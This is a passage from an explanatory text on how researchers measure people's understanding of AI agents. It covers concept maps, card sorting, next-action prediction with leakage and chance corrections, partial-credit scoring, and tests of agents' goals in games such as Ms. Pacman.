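*Measures for explainable AI* illustrates the scoring with an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control. A magnet on the drive shaft lets a control unit sense the shaft's rotation and calculate the car's speed. The unit also runs an electric motor attached to the accelerator linkage. The system keeps adjusting the engine speed until someone or something switches it off.

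Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts in this explanation (such as car speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions. They spell out only two of the propositions, but the six are presumably close to these:

- magnet – mounted on – drive shaft
- control unit – detects – drive shaft rotation
- control unit – calculates – car speed
- control unit – controls – electric motor
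- electric motor – connected to – accelerator linkage
- cruise control – adjusts – engine speed

Suppose a participant, Ana, draws a map with eight propositions:

| Ana's proposition | In the expert's account? | True of this cruise control? |
|---|---|---|
| Control unit – calculates – car speed | Yes | Yes |
| Control unit – controls – electric motor | Yes | Yes |
| Electric motor – connected to – accelerator linkage | Yes | Yes |
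| Cruise control – adjusts – engine speed | Yes | Yes |
| Driver – sets – target speed | No | Yes |
| Satellite signal – tells the car's speed to – control unit | No | No |
| Cruise control – applies – brakes | No | No |
| Control unit – measures – distance to the car in front | No | No |

Her map contains four of the expert's six propositions, so its completeness is 4/6, or 67%. Three of her eight propositions are false, so her error rate is 3/8, or 38%.

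Another participant, Ben, draws only the first four propositions. His completeness is also 67%, but his error rate is zero. Judged by completeness alone, the two are equally knowledgeable, although Ana might expect the car to brake for traffic ahead and Ben has given no sign of believing that. Adding a false belief can't lower completeness, because the score's denominator is the number of propositions in the expert's account. People can even raise their score by connecting everything they can think of.

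Counting concepts instead of propositions would be even less informative, because someone who writes that the electric motor turns the drive shaft has named two of the expert's concepts but misunderstood how they are related.

One score that penalises additions is the intersection over union, which is the Jaccard index applied to the links in two maps instead of the labels from two raters. Ana and the expert share four links and have ten between them, so she scores 0.40. Ben and the expert share four out of six, so he scores 0.67. This separates Ana from Ben, but it also lowers Ana's score for knowing that the driver sets the target speed. If she deleted that true statement, her score would rise to 4/9, or 0.44. A researcher who wants to know about false beliefs therefore has to check whether each proposition is true, not just whether the expert mentioned it.

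The scorer also has to decide what counts as a match. In Hoffman and colleagues' example, one response is that the cruise control "has to control the engine throttle or accelerator". This could match the proposition about the motor, the one about the accelerator linkage, both or neither. The expert's account has only six propositions, so each match adds about 17 percentage points to the completeness score.

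### How far to trust the scores

How closely raters agree depends heavily on the scoring method. In *Concept map assessment of classroom learning*, each pair of graduate students used one of six methods to score maps that students had drawn of terms from one of their courses. Reliability ranged from .23, which is close to useless, to .76, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent scores. The most reliable method was to judge each proposition separately. Since each pair used only one method, some of the differences may come from the pairs rather than the methods.

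A second rater is usually worth paying for. Jimenez (2010), in *Estimating the Reliability of Concept Map Ratings Using a Scoring Rubric*, calculated that adding one would improve reliability more and cost less than having the same rater score the concept maps twice.

Reliable scores may still measure the wrong thing. In *Validity of Concept Mapping for Assessing Mental Models of System Functioning*, Schmidt, Rix and colleagues (2024) tested whether concept map scores have this problem, using 58 apprentice vehicle mechanics in Germany. The apprentices watched three short training videos, then mapped a bicycle, a traffic system and a vehicle's fuel temperature control system. The 39 third-year apprentices had covered fuel temperature control in class, and the 19 second-years had not. Valid scores should therefore differ between the two groups on fuel temperature control but not on the two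 simple systems.

The researchers supplied the concepts and asked for links that explained what each part was for. They divided the number of correct links by the number of links in a reference map. A link could count as correct even if the reference map did not contain it.

| | Simple systems | Fuel temperature control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct links, second-years | .72 | .36 |
| Correct links, third-years | .61 | .57 |
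| Intersection over union, second-years | .43 | .16 |
| Intersection over union, third-years | .40 | .14 |

As expected, the second-years' score for correct links halved when they moved to the unfamiliar system, while the third-years' hardly changed. Part of the gap between the groups on fuel temperature is an artefact, because the second-years worked with an earlier reference map that had 31 links instead of 27, which lowered their scores. But they also drew fewer correct links, averaging 11.3 compared with 15.4, though they had two fewer concepts to connect.

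The intersection over union failed the test because it gave the two groups almost the same score on the system that only one of them had studied.

The reference map was a likely cause of the problem. Schmidt and colleagues had arranged it as a hierarchy, with the system's goal at the top, its functions below that, and its physical parts at the bottom. Two experts in diagnosing vehicle faults helped construct it, but both said they would have organised it around the physical connections between parts, which makes sense for people whose job is to find and replace broken parts. An apprentice who thought like these experts would therefore have lost marks.

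The study did not test whether apprentices with better maps were better at fixing things. St-Cyr and Burns (2002) came closer to testing this with an experiment on ecological interface design, the design of displays that show operators the structure of the process they control. According to *Measures for explainable AI*, participants with better diagrams did not do better on a prediction task. Hoffman and colleagues give no numbers for this result, and their catalogue of methods lists the experiment under card sorting rather than diagramming. The result is a good reason not to assume that diagrams predict performance, but it is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

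Someone with an accurate map of an agent might still predict its behavior poorly. The map can correctly show that the agent favors large forts and healthy enemies without showing which preference takes priority when they conflict, and a prediction may depend on that. People can also predict well from a wrong account. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose stated model fully matched the algorithm averaged 97.5% correct predictions, but 8% of participants scored at least 80% with a model that matched it poorly or not at all.

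### Sorting cards

In card sorting, participants put pictures, objects or labelled cards into groups according to a single criterion. In *Making sense of card sorting data*, Fincher and Tenenberg (2005) recommend the method because it is simple and lets participants use their own terms instead of an expert's. It can also bring out knowledge that people would struggle to put into words. The results are hard to analyse, especially when there are many.

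For an RL agent, the cards could show objects or situations from the game. Participants could sort five objects from the tank game into those the agent would attack, given a free choice, and those it would leave alone. The agent attacks large and small enemy forts but leaves friendly forts, friendly cities and enemy tanks alone. A participant who misplaces only the enemy tank reveals the most common misunderstanding of this agent without having to describe it.

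A common way to score a sort is to check, for every pair of cards, whether the participant and the answer key agree on grouping or separating them. Five cards make ten pairs. A participant who misplaces the tank wrongly groups it with two forts and separates it from two friendly objects, so they agree with the key on six of the ten pairs, or 60%.

This score needs a correction for chance. If participants can make as many groups as they like, someone who leaves every card in its own group also scores 60%, because six of the ten pairs belong apart. That person has shown no knowledge of the agent but gets the same score as the participant who made one mistake.

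Card sorting also leaves out most of what a diagram can show. Hoffman and colleagues note that it yields only similarities between concepts. If someone groups the large and small forts together, the sort does not record why, or whether they know that the agent prefers the large one.

### Choosing or criticising an account

A quicker option is to show participants several explanations or diagrams and ask which is closest to their own view. Hoffman and colleagues call this the nearest neighbour task. For the tank agent, one diagram might show it attacking whichever enemy threatens its friends, and another going for large forts and ignoring tanks.

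Asking people to choose among diagrams makes scoring quick, but the result depends on the options. If the wrong ones are implausible, almost everyone will choose the right one. Wrong options based on mistakes people made in earlier interviews work better. Including "none of these" also helps, since participants whose view is missing would otherwise have to choose a diagram they don't believe. Even then, recognising a good diagram is easier than producing one. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people can overestimate their understanding in this task.

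In ShadowBox Lite, participants read a question, such as how cruise control works, and one proposed answer. They list what is good and bad about the answer, then compare their list with an expert's.

In the cruise-control example, one criticism reads: "I do not think the cruise control detects the engine speed." That claim is not in the explanation, where the control unit detects the rotation of the drive shaft and the cruise control adjusts the engine speed. A researcher would have to ask whether the criticism came from a false belief about cars or from careless reading.

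This method works better for teaching than for measuring, because the proposed answer gives participants much of what they would otherwise have to supply, and the expert's list gives them more. Researchers who want a score should collect the participant's list before showing the expert's, and should not assume that participants knew the points they didn't mention. Hoffman and colleagues describe the result as a quick window into the mental model that may not be thorough.

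### Drawing an agent's policy

A car's parts stay connected in the same way from one minute to the next, but an agent's actions depend on the situation. A map of its policy would therefore need situations, actions, priorities and the conditions under which the agent switches from one action to another. For the tank agent, it might include:

- enemy fort on the map – leads to – attack on fort
- large fort – preferred to – small fort
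- enemy tank – attacked only if – no other enemy on the map
- tank close to death – leads to – reckless attacks

Participants would need some training to draw a condition such as "only if", because a simple arrow between "agent" and "enemy tank" can't show it. Researchers could supply a few types of link, such as "preferred to", "only if" and "until", but this would suggest to participants that the agent has rules of those kinds.

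The larger difficulty is producing the expert's map, because nobody can read the full set of rules out of a neural policy the way mechanics can take a vehicle apart. The tank-game rubric showed what can go wrong when designers' intentions are used instead. One alternative is to train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent, and draw the reference map from that. The researchers would then have to report how often the tree and the agent choose the same action, since the map may be wrong wherever they differ.

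Another option is to check each proposition that participants draw against the agent's behaviour, without a complete reference map, as the tank-game researchers could have done with their rubric. The best test of a preference between large and small forts is a set of maps in which two enemy forts differ only in size, because large forts might also tend to have more health in ordinary games. The result will depend on which situations the researchers generate.

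Testing propositions one at a time gives an error rate but not a completeness score, because nobody knows how many true propositions there are about a neural policy. Researchers can still list the behaviours they consider most important and count how many each participant includes, as long as they don't present the result as a percentage of everything there is to know.

These problems may help explain why studies of game-playing agents have favoured other methods. *Measures for explainable AI* lists its examples of research on game agents under think-aloud and task reflection, not under diagramming or card sorting. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, likewise single out prediction tasks followed by interviews as promising for studying mental models of AI. Time is probably another reason. The apprentices needed a 90-minute class to learn the method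 and draw three maps, and participants in a study of an agent also need time to watch the agent play.

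## Asking people to predict the agent's next action

In next-action prediction, participants look at a situation and say what the agent will do. The researcher compares each answer with what the agent actually does. Nobody has to label transcripts or draw a reference map. Gyevnar and Towers note that the test works in almost any environment.

Predicting an agent's next action is a form of forward simulation, which means predicting a system's output for a given input. Much of the best advice on running such tests comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, such as labeling film reviews as positive or negative.

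### Designing the test

Researchers first have to choose which situations to ask about. If the agent usually does what any sensible player would do, participants can score well by working out the sensible move, without knowing anything about the agent. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with the same problem in classifiers by balancing the cases the classifier got right against those it got wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer. The equivalent for an agent is to include plenty of situations in which it does something a good player would not do.

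Researchers also have to decide whether participants can see an explanation while they predict. Gyevnar and Towers allow this, so their test measures whether people can work out the right action from an explanation. In the tank game, people saw the explanation of each action only after they had predicted it, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier explanations. *RACCER* (2023) separates the two stages completely. Participants first study 10 situations, along with the agent's action and examples of situations in which it would act differently. They then predict its action in 10 situations with no explanations. A test that hides explanations during prediction is a better measure of the participant's mental model.

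The number of possible answers also varies. Participants in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) predicted only whether the agent would go up or down. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), they watched a 10-second clip of a game and chose between three written descriptions of the next action, or answered "I don't know". That option makes scores harder to compare. Cautious people will choose it and score nothing, while people who know just as little but guess will be right about a third of the time. Hase and Bansal avoided this by making everyone answer every question.

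Feedback during the test lets participants correct their mental models as they go. This is useful for studying learning, though participants in the tank game got feedback after every prediction and didn't improve. Researchers who want to measure what people know at one moment should withhold the answers until the end.

Researchers can also ask participants to explain each prediction and rate their confidence in it. Explanations help show whether a prediction comes from knowledge of the agent or from general good sense. One participant in the board-game study described below had "little reason to support this" except that it was a possible good move. Confidence ratings can help distinguish lucky guesses from predictions the participant believed in, although they have problems of their own. The tank-game researchers asked for reasons but left out confidence ratings to save time.

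### How an explanation can leak the answer

An explanation gives away the answer when it shows participants which action the agent will take. In the tank game, reward bars would have done this if participants had seen them before predicting. Each possible action had its own bars, and the agent always took the action with the highest total, so participants could have predicted correctly just by comparing the totals.

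Hase and Bansal found that three earlier studies of classifiers had used the same cases for the explanations and the test questions. In their own study, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again.

Before seeing any explanations, participants predicted the agent's next action correctly 69.7% of the time. The five kinds of explanation changed this by between −2.6 and +5.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The study had only 32 participants and margins of error of roughly ±9 to 12 points, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. But participants answered the same questions twice, which should have improved their accuracy a little even if the explanations were useless.

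Some researchers want to test an explanation of the very action that participants are predicting. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, devised a correction for this. They record whether the person or program making the predictions is right when given:

- the case and the explanation;
- the case alone;
- the explanation alone.

If the explanation alone is enough, they count it as leaking. They then work out how much the explanation improves accuracy over the case alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two results:

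$\text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}}+\text{LAS}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 50% to 95%, while the other 10 raise it from 50% to 60%. The overall improvement is 41.5 points, but the adjusted score is (45 + 10) / 2 = 27.5.

This figure is still generous, because 22.5 of the 27.5 points come from explanations that give the answer away. It is also unstable. The 10 non-leaking explanations count for as much as the other 90, so one changed answer among them moves the adjusted score by 5 points. Such imbalances are common. Hase, Zhang and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one collection and 97% in another. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that leakage this frequent may make the correction ineffective.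 Testing people on new situations is simpler and safer than correcting for leakage.

Explanations can also leak the answer after researchers have tried to prevent it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models in place of people to predict what text classifiers would do. In some tests they replaced the category names with numbers, so that the language models would have to learn from the explanations. The highest-scoring "explanation" revealed which number stood for which name and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. The researchers recommend including a deliberately leaky explanation like this for comparison. A study of an agent could show one group only the name of the action. If an explanation improves people's predictions no more than that, it may not have taught them anything beyond the name.

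### Right-or-wrong scores and guessing

Researchers usually score predictions by counting the correct ones. Someone guessing at random on the tank game's 14 four-way choices would get 3.5 right on average, and 7 or more right about 4% of the time. If all 124 participants had guessed, about five would have scored 7 or more. One person's good score is therefore weak evidence that they understand the agent.

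A chance-corrected score shows how far someone has got from guessing to perfection:

$\text{corrected score}=\dfrac{p-c}{1-c}$

Here *p* is the proportion of correct predictions and *c* is the proportion expected from guessing. Guessing gives a score of 0, predicting every action correctly gives 1, and doing worse than guessing gives a negative score. Someone who gets half of their predictions right scores 0 if there are two options, 0.33 if there are four and 0.49 if there are 36.

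Setting *c* to one divided by the number of options is often too lenient. On a tank-game map with two enemies and two friends, someone who knew only how the game was scored could rule out the friends and be right half the time. With *c* = 0.25, the formula would give them 0.33 for understanding the agent, even though they knew only the rules. A better baseline is the score of people who know the rules but have never seen the agent play.

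Poché and colleagues' results suggest that this could make a large difference. On several sets of texts, language models predicted more than 70% of a classifier's outputs after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the categories. The test included equal numbers of the classifier's right and wrong answers, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. To score above 70%, the models must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations usually changed their scores only a little. People might make more use of explanations than language models do, but they too can predict a lot from knowing the task.

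### Floor and ceiling effects in the tank game

Eight of the tank game's 14 decision points were either very easy or very hard. At four of them, at least 75% of the people who had seen no explanation predicted correctly. At another four, no group did better than guessing. That left six decision points where the explanations had much room to make a difference.

The very low scores are still informative. At decision point 10, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. If these roughly 31 people had been guessing at random, seven or eight should have been right, and the chance of all being wrong would be about 1 in 7,000. They must have shared some false idea about the agent. One of them chose a target because it had the "Lowest HP out of the 3 big fort", but the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest.

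Anderson and colleagues point out that adding up scores from such different situations can cancel out real effects. An explanation that helps with one kind of decision and hurts with another can appear to have no effect. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each situation separately, but the more comparisons they make, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance.

### Giving partial credit

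Under right-or-wrong scoring, a participant who predicts the agent's second choice scores zero, the same as one who predicts its worst. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) propose four ways to measure how wrong a prediction is, all based on the agent's own estimates of how good each action is.

In their notation, *â* is the action the agent took and *aᵢ* is the action that participant *i* predicted. *V* is the value the agent gives an action, and *R* is the action's place when the agent's options are ranked by value. Loss in value is the difference between the values of the two actions:

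$LV(\hat{a},a_i)=V(\hat{a})-V(a_i)$

If the agent values two actions equally, a participant who predicts either of them loses nothing.

Loss in rank is the number of places between the two actions:

$LR(\hat{a},a_i)=R(\hat{a})-R(a_i)$

If the best action has rank 1, this formula gives negative numbers, but Koujalgi and colleagues report the losses as positive.

The tank agent's Q-values at the first decision point were 31, −28, −284 and −313:

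| Predicted action | Q-value | Right or wrong | Loss in value | Loss in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's best | 31 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Second-best | −28 | Wrong | 59 | 1 |
| Third-best | −284 | Wrong | 315 | 2 |
| Worst | −313 | Wrong | 344 | 3 |

Loss in value shows when the second-best action was a much smaller mistake than the third-best, while loss in rank treats each step down the list as equal. Loss in rank is more useful when an agent's values have no clear meaning, or when a few enormous values would otherwise dominate the results.

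Graded loss in rank, which Koujalgi and colleagues call discretized loss in rank, sorts the ranks into a few bands:

$DLR(\hat{a},a_i)=D\left(LR(\hat{a},a_i)\right)$

*D* is the researcher's rule for making the bands. For a board with 36 squares, Koujalgi and colleagues gave an A for any of the agent's top four squares, a B for the next four, a C for the four after that, a D for the next four, and an F for anything lower. Grades are easy to read, but the agent's first and fourth choices both get an A.

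The last measure, modified rank-biased overlap, gives one score to a whole group. The researchers treat the group's predictions as votes and list the actions from most to least popular, leaving out any that got no votes. They then compare this list with the agent's own ranking:

$\text{mRBO}=\dfrac{|S_{:k}\cap T_{:k}|}{|S|}\,p^{k}+\dfrac{1-p}{p}\displaystyle\sum_{d=1}^{k}\dfrac{|S_{:d}\cap T_{:d}|}{\min(|S|,d)}\,p^{d}$

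*S* is the shorter list, *T* is the longer one and *k* is the length of *T*. At each depth *d*, the formula calculates what share of the top *d* entries the two lists have in common. A number *p* between 0 and 1 controls how much more the top of the list counts than the bottom. The score is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for none.

For example, one group in the board-game study gave most of its votes to the agent's best square and the rest to the agent's third-best. The lists agree fully at depth 1, half at depth 2, and fully from depth 3 onwards. With *p* = 0.9, which fits the published scores, depth 2 has a weight of 0.09. The group loses half of that, 0.045, and scores 0.955.

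The standard formula gave this group 0.65 but gave only 0.57 to a group in which everybody chose the best square, because it penalised the unanimous group for having a short list. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore changed the formula, and the unanimous group now scores 1.

### The board-game study

Koujalgi and colleagues tested these measures with 86 people, none of whom studied computer science. The game was a larger version of noughts and crosses, with 36 squares and four in a row to win. (The paper gives the number of possible actions as 144 in one place, apparently by multiplying 36 by four.) For each square, the agent's neural network estimated the chances of winning, losing and drawing. The square's score was the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, and it served as a Q-value.

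The researchers divided participants into eight groups, one for each combination of three charts of the agent's scores, from none to all three. Participants watched the agent play three games, then predicted four of its moves by choosing a column and a row. They could look back at its earlier moves and any charts their group had, but they saw nothing about the next move until they had answered.

The four questions received 10, 3, 3 and 80 correct predictions, respectively. Guessing among 36 squares would produce two or three correct answers per question, so people did about as well as chance on the second and third. Nearly everyone predicted the fourth move, which was a winning one. The groups did not differ significantly when predictions were scored as right or wrong.

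Partial credit shows that people were not guessing on the second and third predictions. On the second, 62% chose the same wrong square, which was one of the agent's top four. On the third, 44% agreed on a wrong square. But grading the answers still didn't distinguish the groups on these two predictions, because most people had been marked wrong before and most now got an A.

Loss in rank did differ between the groups on the first prediction (p = .042). The difference came from 13 people who had seen two of the charts, one showing each square's scores on the board and the other ranking the squares from best to worst. They were off by 15.4 ranks on average, compared with 10.6 for people with no charts. Random picks among the empty squares would have been off by about 16.5. Without these 13 people, the difference was no longer significant (p = .68).

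One such result is weak evidence. Even if the charts had no effect, tests on four separate predictions would have a 19% chance of producing at least one result below .05. A common correction for four tests requires a p-value below .0125, and this result does not meet that threshold. Koujalgi and colleagues also tried more than one measure, which made a chance finding more likely. They present the result as a real difference that could not be detected by scoring predictions as right or wrong, but another study would have to replicate it before anyone could be confident of that. Elsewhere they are more cautious and say it is unclear whether their methods are good enough.

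The measures may still be worth using because they showed that most people had picked one of the agent's favourite squares, which right-or-wrong scoring missed. How well a measure describes people's mistakes doesn't depend on whether the charts in this study changed those mistakes.

### Rescoring the tank game

Koujalgi and colleagues also applied their measures to the 124 people in the tank-game experiment. They added up each person's losses over the 14 predictions and found no significant difference among the four groups in loss in rank (p = .59) or loss in value (p = .87). The group overlap score produced many ties. People with both explanations had the best or joint-best score at 10 decision points, compared with 8 for people with neither.

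Harsh scoring alone therefore does not explain the original lack of an overall difference. But adding up the losses has the same weakness as adding up right answers, since an explanation's benefits in one situation can cancel out its harm in another. Loss in value has a further problem in this game, because a few bad predictions can decide a person's total. Predicting the worst action at the first decision point adds 344 points to the loss, more than making the 59-point mistake five times.

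### Whether the agent's values identify near misses

Partial credit uses the agent's own values to judge which wrong answers are nearly right, and those values may be unreliable. An agent that picks the highest-valued action only needs to rank the best action first, so it can play well even if its estimates for the other actions are poor. The tank agent's Q-values included exaggerated penalties for harming friends, and these affect how much a participant loses for each wrong answer.

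Two actions can also have similar values for different reasons. Suppose the soldier in Gyevnar and Towers' grid world gives almost the same value to protecting a villager and hunting a skeleton. A participant who predicts that it will hunt when it protects would lose almost nothing, even though they were wrong about its goal. Koujalgi and colleagues give a similar example from basketball. A two-point jump shot looks like a three-point one but is worth the same as a dunk. If the agent takes the two-point jump shot, whether a three-point shot or a dunk is the closer prediction depends on whether the researcher cares about how actions look or what they achieve.

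Researchers can check how much this matters by asking people who know the game well to rate how similar the actions are, and seeing whether the results change. They should also report right-or-wrong scores, which don't depend on the agent's values, alongside partial credit.

### A follow-up with 69 people

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues used the measure in *Loss in Value* to look for the people and situations that explanations served badly. Their study used the same kind of board game, with 69 participants who had no background in AI. Of these, 34 used the original charts and 35 used a version redesigned to suit people with a wider range of problem-solving styles. Each participant made 17 predictions over three games, giving a reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 10 for every prediction.

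The redesign did not improve predictions overall. According to the study's full report, *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), the average loss was 0.126 with the new version and 0.113 with the original, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .089). The redesign's effect varied from one prediction to another (p = .039). Hamid and colleagues picked out six moves where the groups looked different on a graph, and they say that right-or-wrong scoring revealed only one of these.

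The most interesting of the six was the ninth move of the first game. The new version listed the agent's five best options from its *previous* move. The list explained that move, but it also partly served as a hint about the next one. It was a good guide if little had changed since then, but the opponent's reply could make it out of date. The agent's actual choice at the ninth move was not on the list, and only 8 of the 35 people with the new version predicted it, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original.

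But these figures are a count of right and wrong answers, and luck would rarely produce such a large gap on a single question. Right-or-wrong scoring could therefore have revealed the problem, so the advantage of loss in value in this study is smaller than Hamid and colleagues suggest. Looking at each prediction separately and reading what people had written about the list helped most.

Their results about who benefited are less certain. They compared people with different problem-solving styles, such as those who gather a lot of information before acting and those who do not. At some moves the redesign seemed to help one group and harm the other, but Hamid and colleagues judged this from graphs of small groups. They also report that women predicted significantly better than men with both versions, but according to the full report, prediction error did not differ significantly by gender.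 The two reports may have made different comparisons, but neither gives enough detail to tell.

Hamid and colleagues also changed the measure slightly by ignoring the sign of the loss. The loss is negative when the agent values its action less than the one the participant predicted, which could happen because this agent did not always choose its highest-scoring square. Suppose it takes a square worth 0.20 when its best is worth 0.25. A participant who predicted the best square gets an error of 0.05, the same as someone who predicted a square worth 0.15. This is a reasonable measure of how far a prediction was from what the agent did, but it penalises a participant who correctly understood what the agent preferred.

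### Large and continuous action spaces

Partial credit should be most useful where there are too many actions for anyone to predict the exact one. Koujalgi and colleagues cite an estimate that the strategy game StarCraft II has an average of about 10²⁶ legal actions at every step. Right-or-wrong scoring would be useless there if participants could answer freely. So far, researchers have tested these measures with only 4 and 36 options, and Koujalgi and colleagues say further studies are needed to show how well the measures work elsewhere.

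Loss in value should be easier to adapt than loss in rank, because it needs the values of only two actions, the one the agent took and the one the participant predicted, while a full ranking needs a value for every action. Some agents output only an action, so right-or-wrong scoring is the only one of these options that works for them. If an agent gives each action a probability, researchers could use the probabilities in place of values.

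For continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, a researcher could measure how far the predicted angle is from the real one. This would not require the agent's value estimates, but a difference of five degrees may be harmless on an empty road and disastrous next to a cyclist. Loss in value could reflect this difference in consequences, provided the agent accurately estimates the value of different angles.

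Another solution is to offer participants a short list of actions, as Gyevnar and Towers suggest. As with a choice between diagrams, the wrong answers need to be plausible. Researchers could choose them from different places in the agent's ranking of actions, and include some that would tempt a sensible player. They could also group similar actions and ask, for example, whether the agent will attack or retreat.

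Gyevnar and Towers point out that a single action may reveal little when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of them to reach its goal. They suggest asking people to predict several actions in a row. But exact sequences quickly become hard to predict. Someone guessing among four actions each time has a 1 in 64 chance of getting three in a row right, and an early mistake can mean that they make all their later predictions for the wrong situation.

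The questions should depend on what users need to know. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* gives the example of someone buying a self-driving car, who may need to predict whether it will brake for a pedestrian but not which route it will take. Researchers testing that buyer could ask "Will it brake?" in many different situations, and would not need to ask for the exact pedal pressure.

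## Asking about goals, priorities, counterfactuals and failures

Someone can predict that a Ms. Pacman agent will turn left without knowing whether it is heading for a pill or running from a ghost. Researchers therefore use other tests to ask people directly about the agent's long-term goals and its limits.

### The catalogue of Gyevnar and Towers

Gyevnar and Towers collected tests for two uses of explanations. One is debugging, when developers check an agent's decisions or investigate a fault. The other is teaming, when people work alongside the agent. Apart from next-action prediction, their catalogue contains these tests:

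| Test | What the participant does | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Picks the agent's overall goal from a list | Easy to measure, and still works when the environment varies | Researchers must write several reward functions and train an agent on each |
| Sub-goal | Picks what the agent is trying to do over its next handful of actions | Informative when a task takes many actions | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
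| Counterfactual | Picks or makes a change to the situation that would alter the agent's action | Easy to check, and works in any environment | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
| Time taken | Answers questions or does a task while researchers time them | Easy to measure | Very noisy |
| Team score | Completes a task with the agent | Usually easy to measure | A team can do well without any explanation |
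| Conflict | Works with the agent while researchers count how often they get in each other's way | A practical problem in real teams | Hard to measure |

A question cannot test an explanation that gives away its answer. Asking about the agent's goal is pointless if the explanation states it, and so is asking people to predict the next action if the explanation names it. A question about sub-goals can be used even when the explanation mentions both the goal and the next action.

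Response time is useful alongside another test but is a poor measure on its own, since people may answer quickly because the explanation was clear or because they gave up and guessed. Gyevnar and Towers suggest checking whether right answers take more or less time than wrong ones.

The teaming measures measure the mental model less directly. In the grid world with the soldier and the villager, if the two stayed side by side all game, the soldier could always defend the villager, but the villager might never farm. A count of the villager's injuries would make this look like excellent teamwork. The team's score would be a better measure, but it also depends on how well the person plays.

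Researchers can ask people how agents work together without having them join the team. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They did better with a summary designed to show the coordination than with a separate flowchart for each agent.

### Training agents with known priorities

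Nobody can look up an agent's goal in its neural network, so researchers usually create the answer in advance. They train several agents in the same environment with different rewards, then ask participants what each one values. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with four agents driving on a simulated highway:

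| Agent | Reward for changing lanes | Reward for speeding up | Reward for being in the right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Participants compared two kinds of reward at a time and said which one the agent put first, or that it was indifferent between them.

An agent doesn't always prioritise what earns the largest reward. Septon and colleagues also trained three Ms. Pacman agents. In this game, eating a power pill briefly turns the ghosts blue, and Pacman can then eat them. One agent got 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but it concentrated on normal pills because the maze is full of them. The researchers therefore watched each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games before deciding the right answers.

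Similarly, if the Fast and Furious agent had many more chances to change lanes on the highway than to speed up, a participant who said that it cared most about changing lanes might be describing its behaviour correctly. Watching the agents first, as the researchers did for Ms. Pacman, is a sensible precaution in any environment.

### Asking which object matters most

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether counterfactual pictures help people work out an agent's goals. The study trained three Ms. Pacman agents. One received the game's normal rewards, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another received rewards only for eating power pills, and the third received 1 point for every step it survived.

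For each agent, participants saw pictures of five important moments from its games and the action it chose in each. Some also saw an altered version of each picture, meant to make the agent act differently, and could use a slider to blend the two. A neural network made the alterations, using either the researchers' new method or an older one.

Participants then chose up to two objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy. The options were Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. Participants scored a point for an agent only if they picked the right object and no wrong one. Choosing Pacman counted as neither right nor wrong, since every agent needs Pacman's position.

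| What participants saw | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No altered pictures | 30 | 0.80 |
| Pictures from the older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Pictures from the new method | 23 | 1.65 |

Someone who picked one object other than Pacman at random would average 0.6. People without the altered pictures therefore did little better than guessing, and the altered pictures roughly doubled the average score (p = .001).

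Uneven exclusions are a small problem for this comparison. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and removed those who never looked at the altered pictures, gave nonsensical answers or finished much too quickly. This removed seven people from the group with the new pictures and nobody from the group without pictures, to which the first criterion could not apply. But if those seven had scored 0.8, the average for the group without pictures, their group would still have averaged about 1.45.

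The reason the pictures helped is less clear. In computer tests on these three agents, the new method's pictures changed the agent's action as intended only 46% to 59% of the time, and the older method's 20% to 28%. The researchers had expected the older pictures to mislead people, yet people who saw them scored higher than those who saw none. Perhaps the pictures drew attention to the objects that changed, which was enough to answer a question about objects even when the change would not have altered the agent's action.

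The question also leaves out how the agent responds to the object. A participant who thought the third agent was chasing ghosts would pick "ghosts" and get full marks, although the agent was avoiding them. Asking participants for a sentence about how the agent responds to the object would catch this mistake.

### Asking which reward the agent puts first

Septon and colleagues asked about an agent's trade-offs more directly, with questions that compared pairs of rewards. They analysed answers from 127 people for the highway and 159 for Ms. Pacman. Participants saw either typical moments or moments when the agent's choice mattered a lot. Half of the groups watched short videos of these moments, and the other half saw still pictures with reward bars.

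People who saw reward bars gave more correct answers in both environments. Choosing important moments for the videos helped people who watched Ms. Pacman (p = .002), but not those who watched the highway environment.

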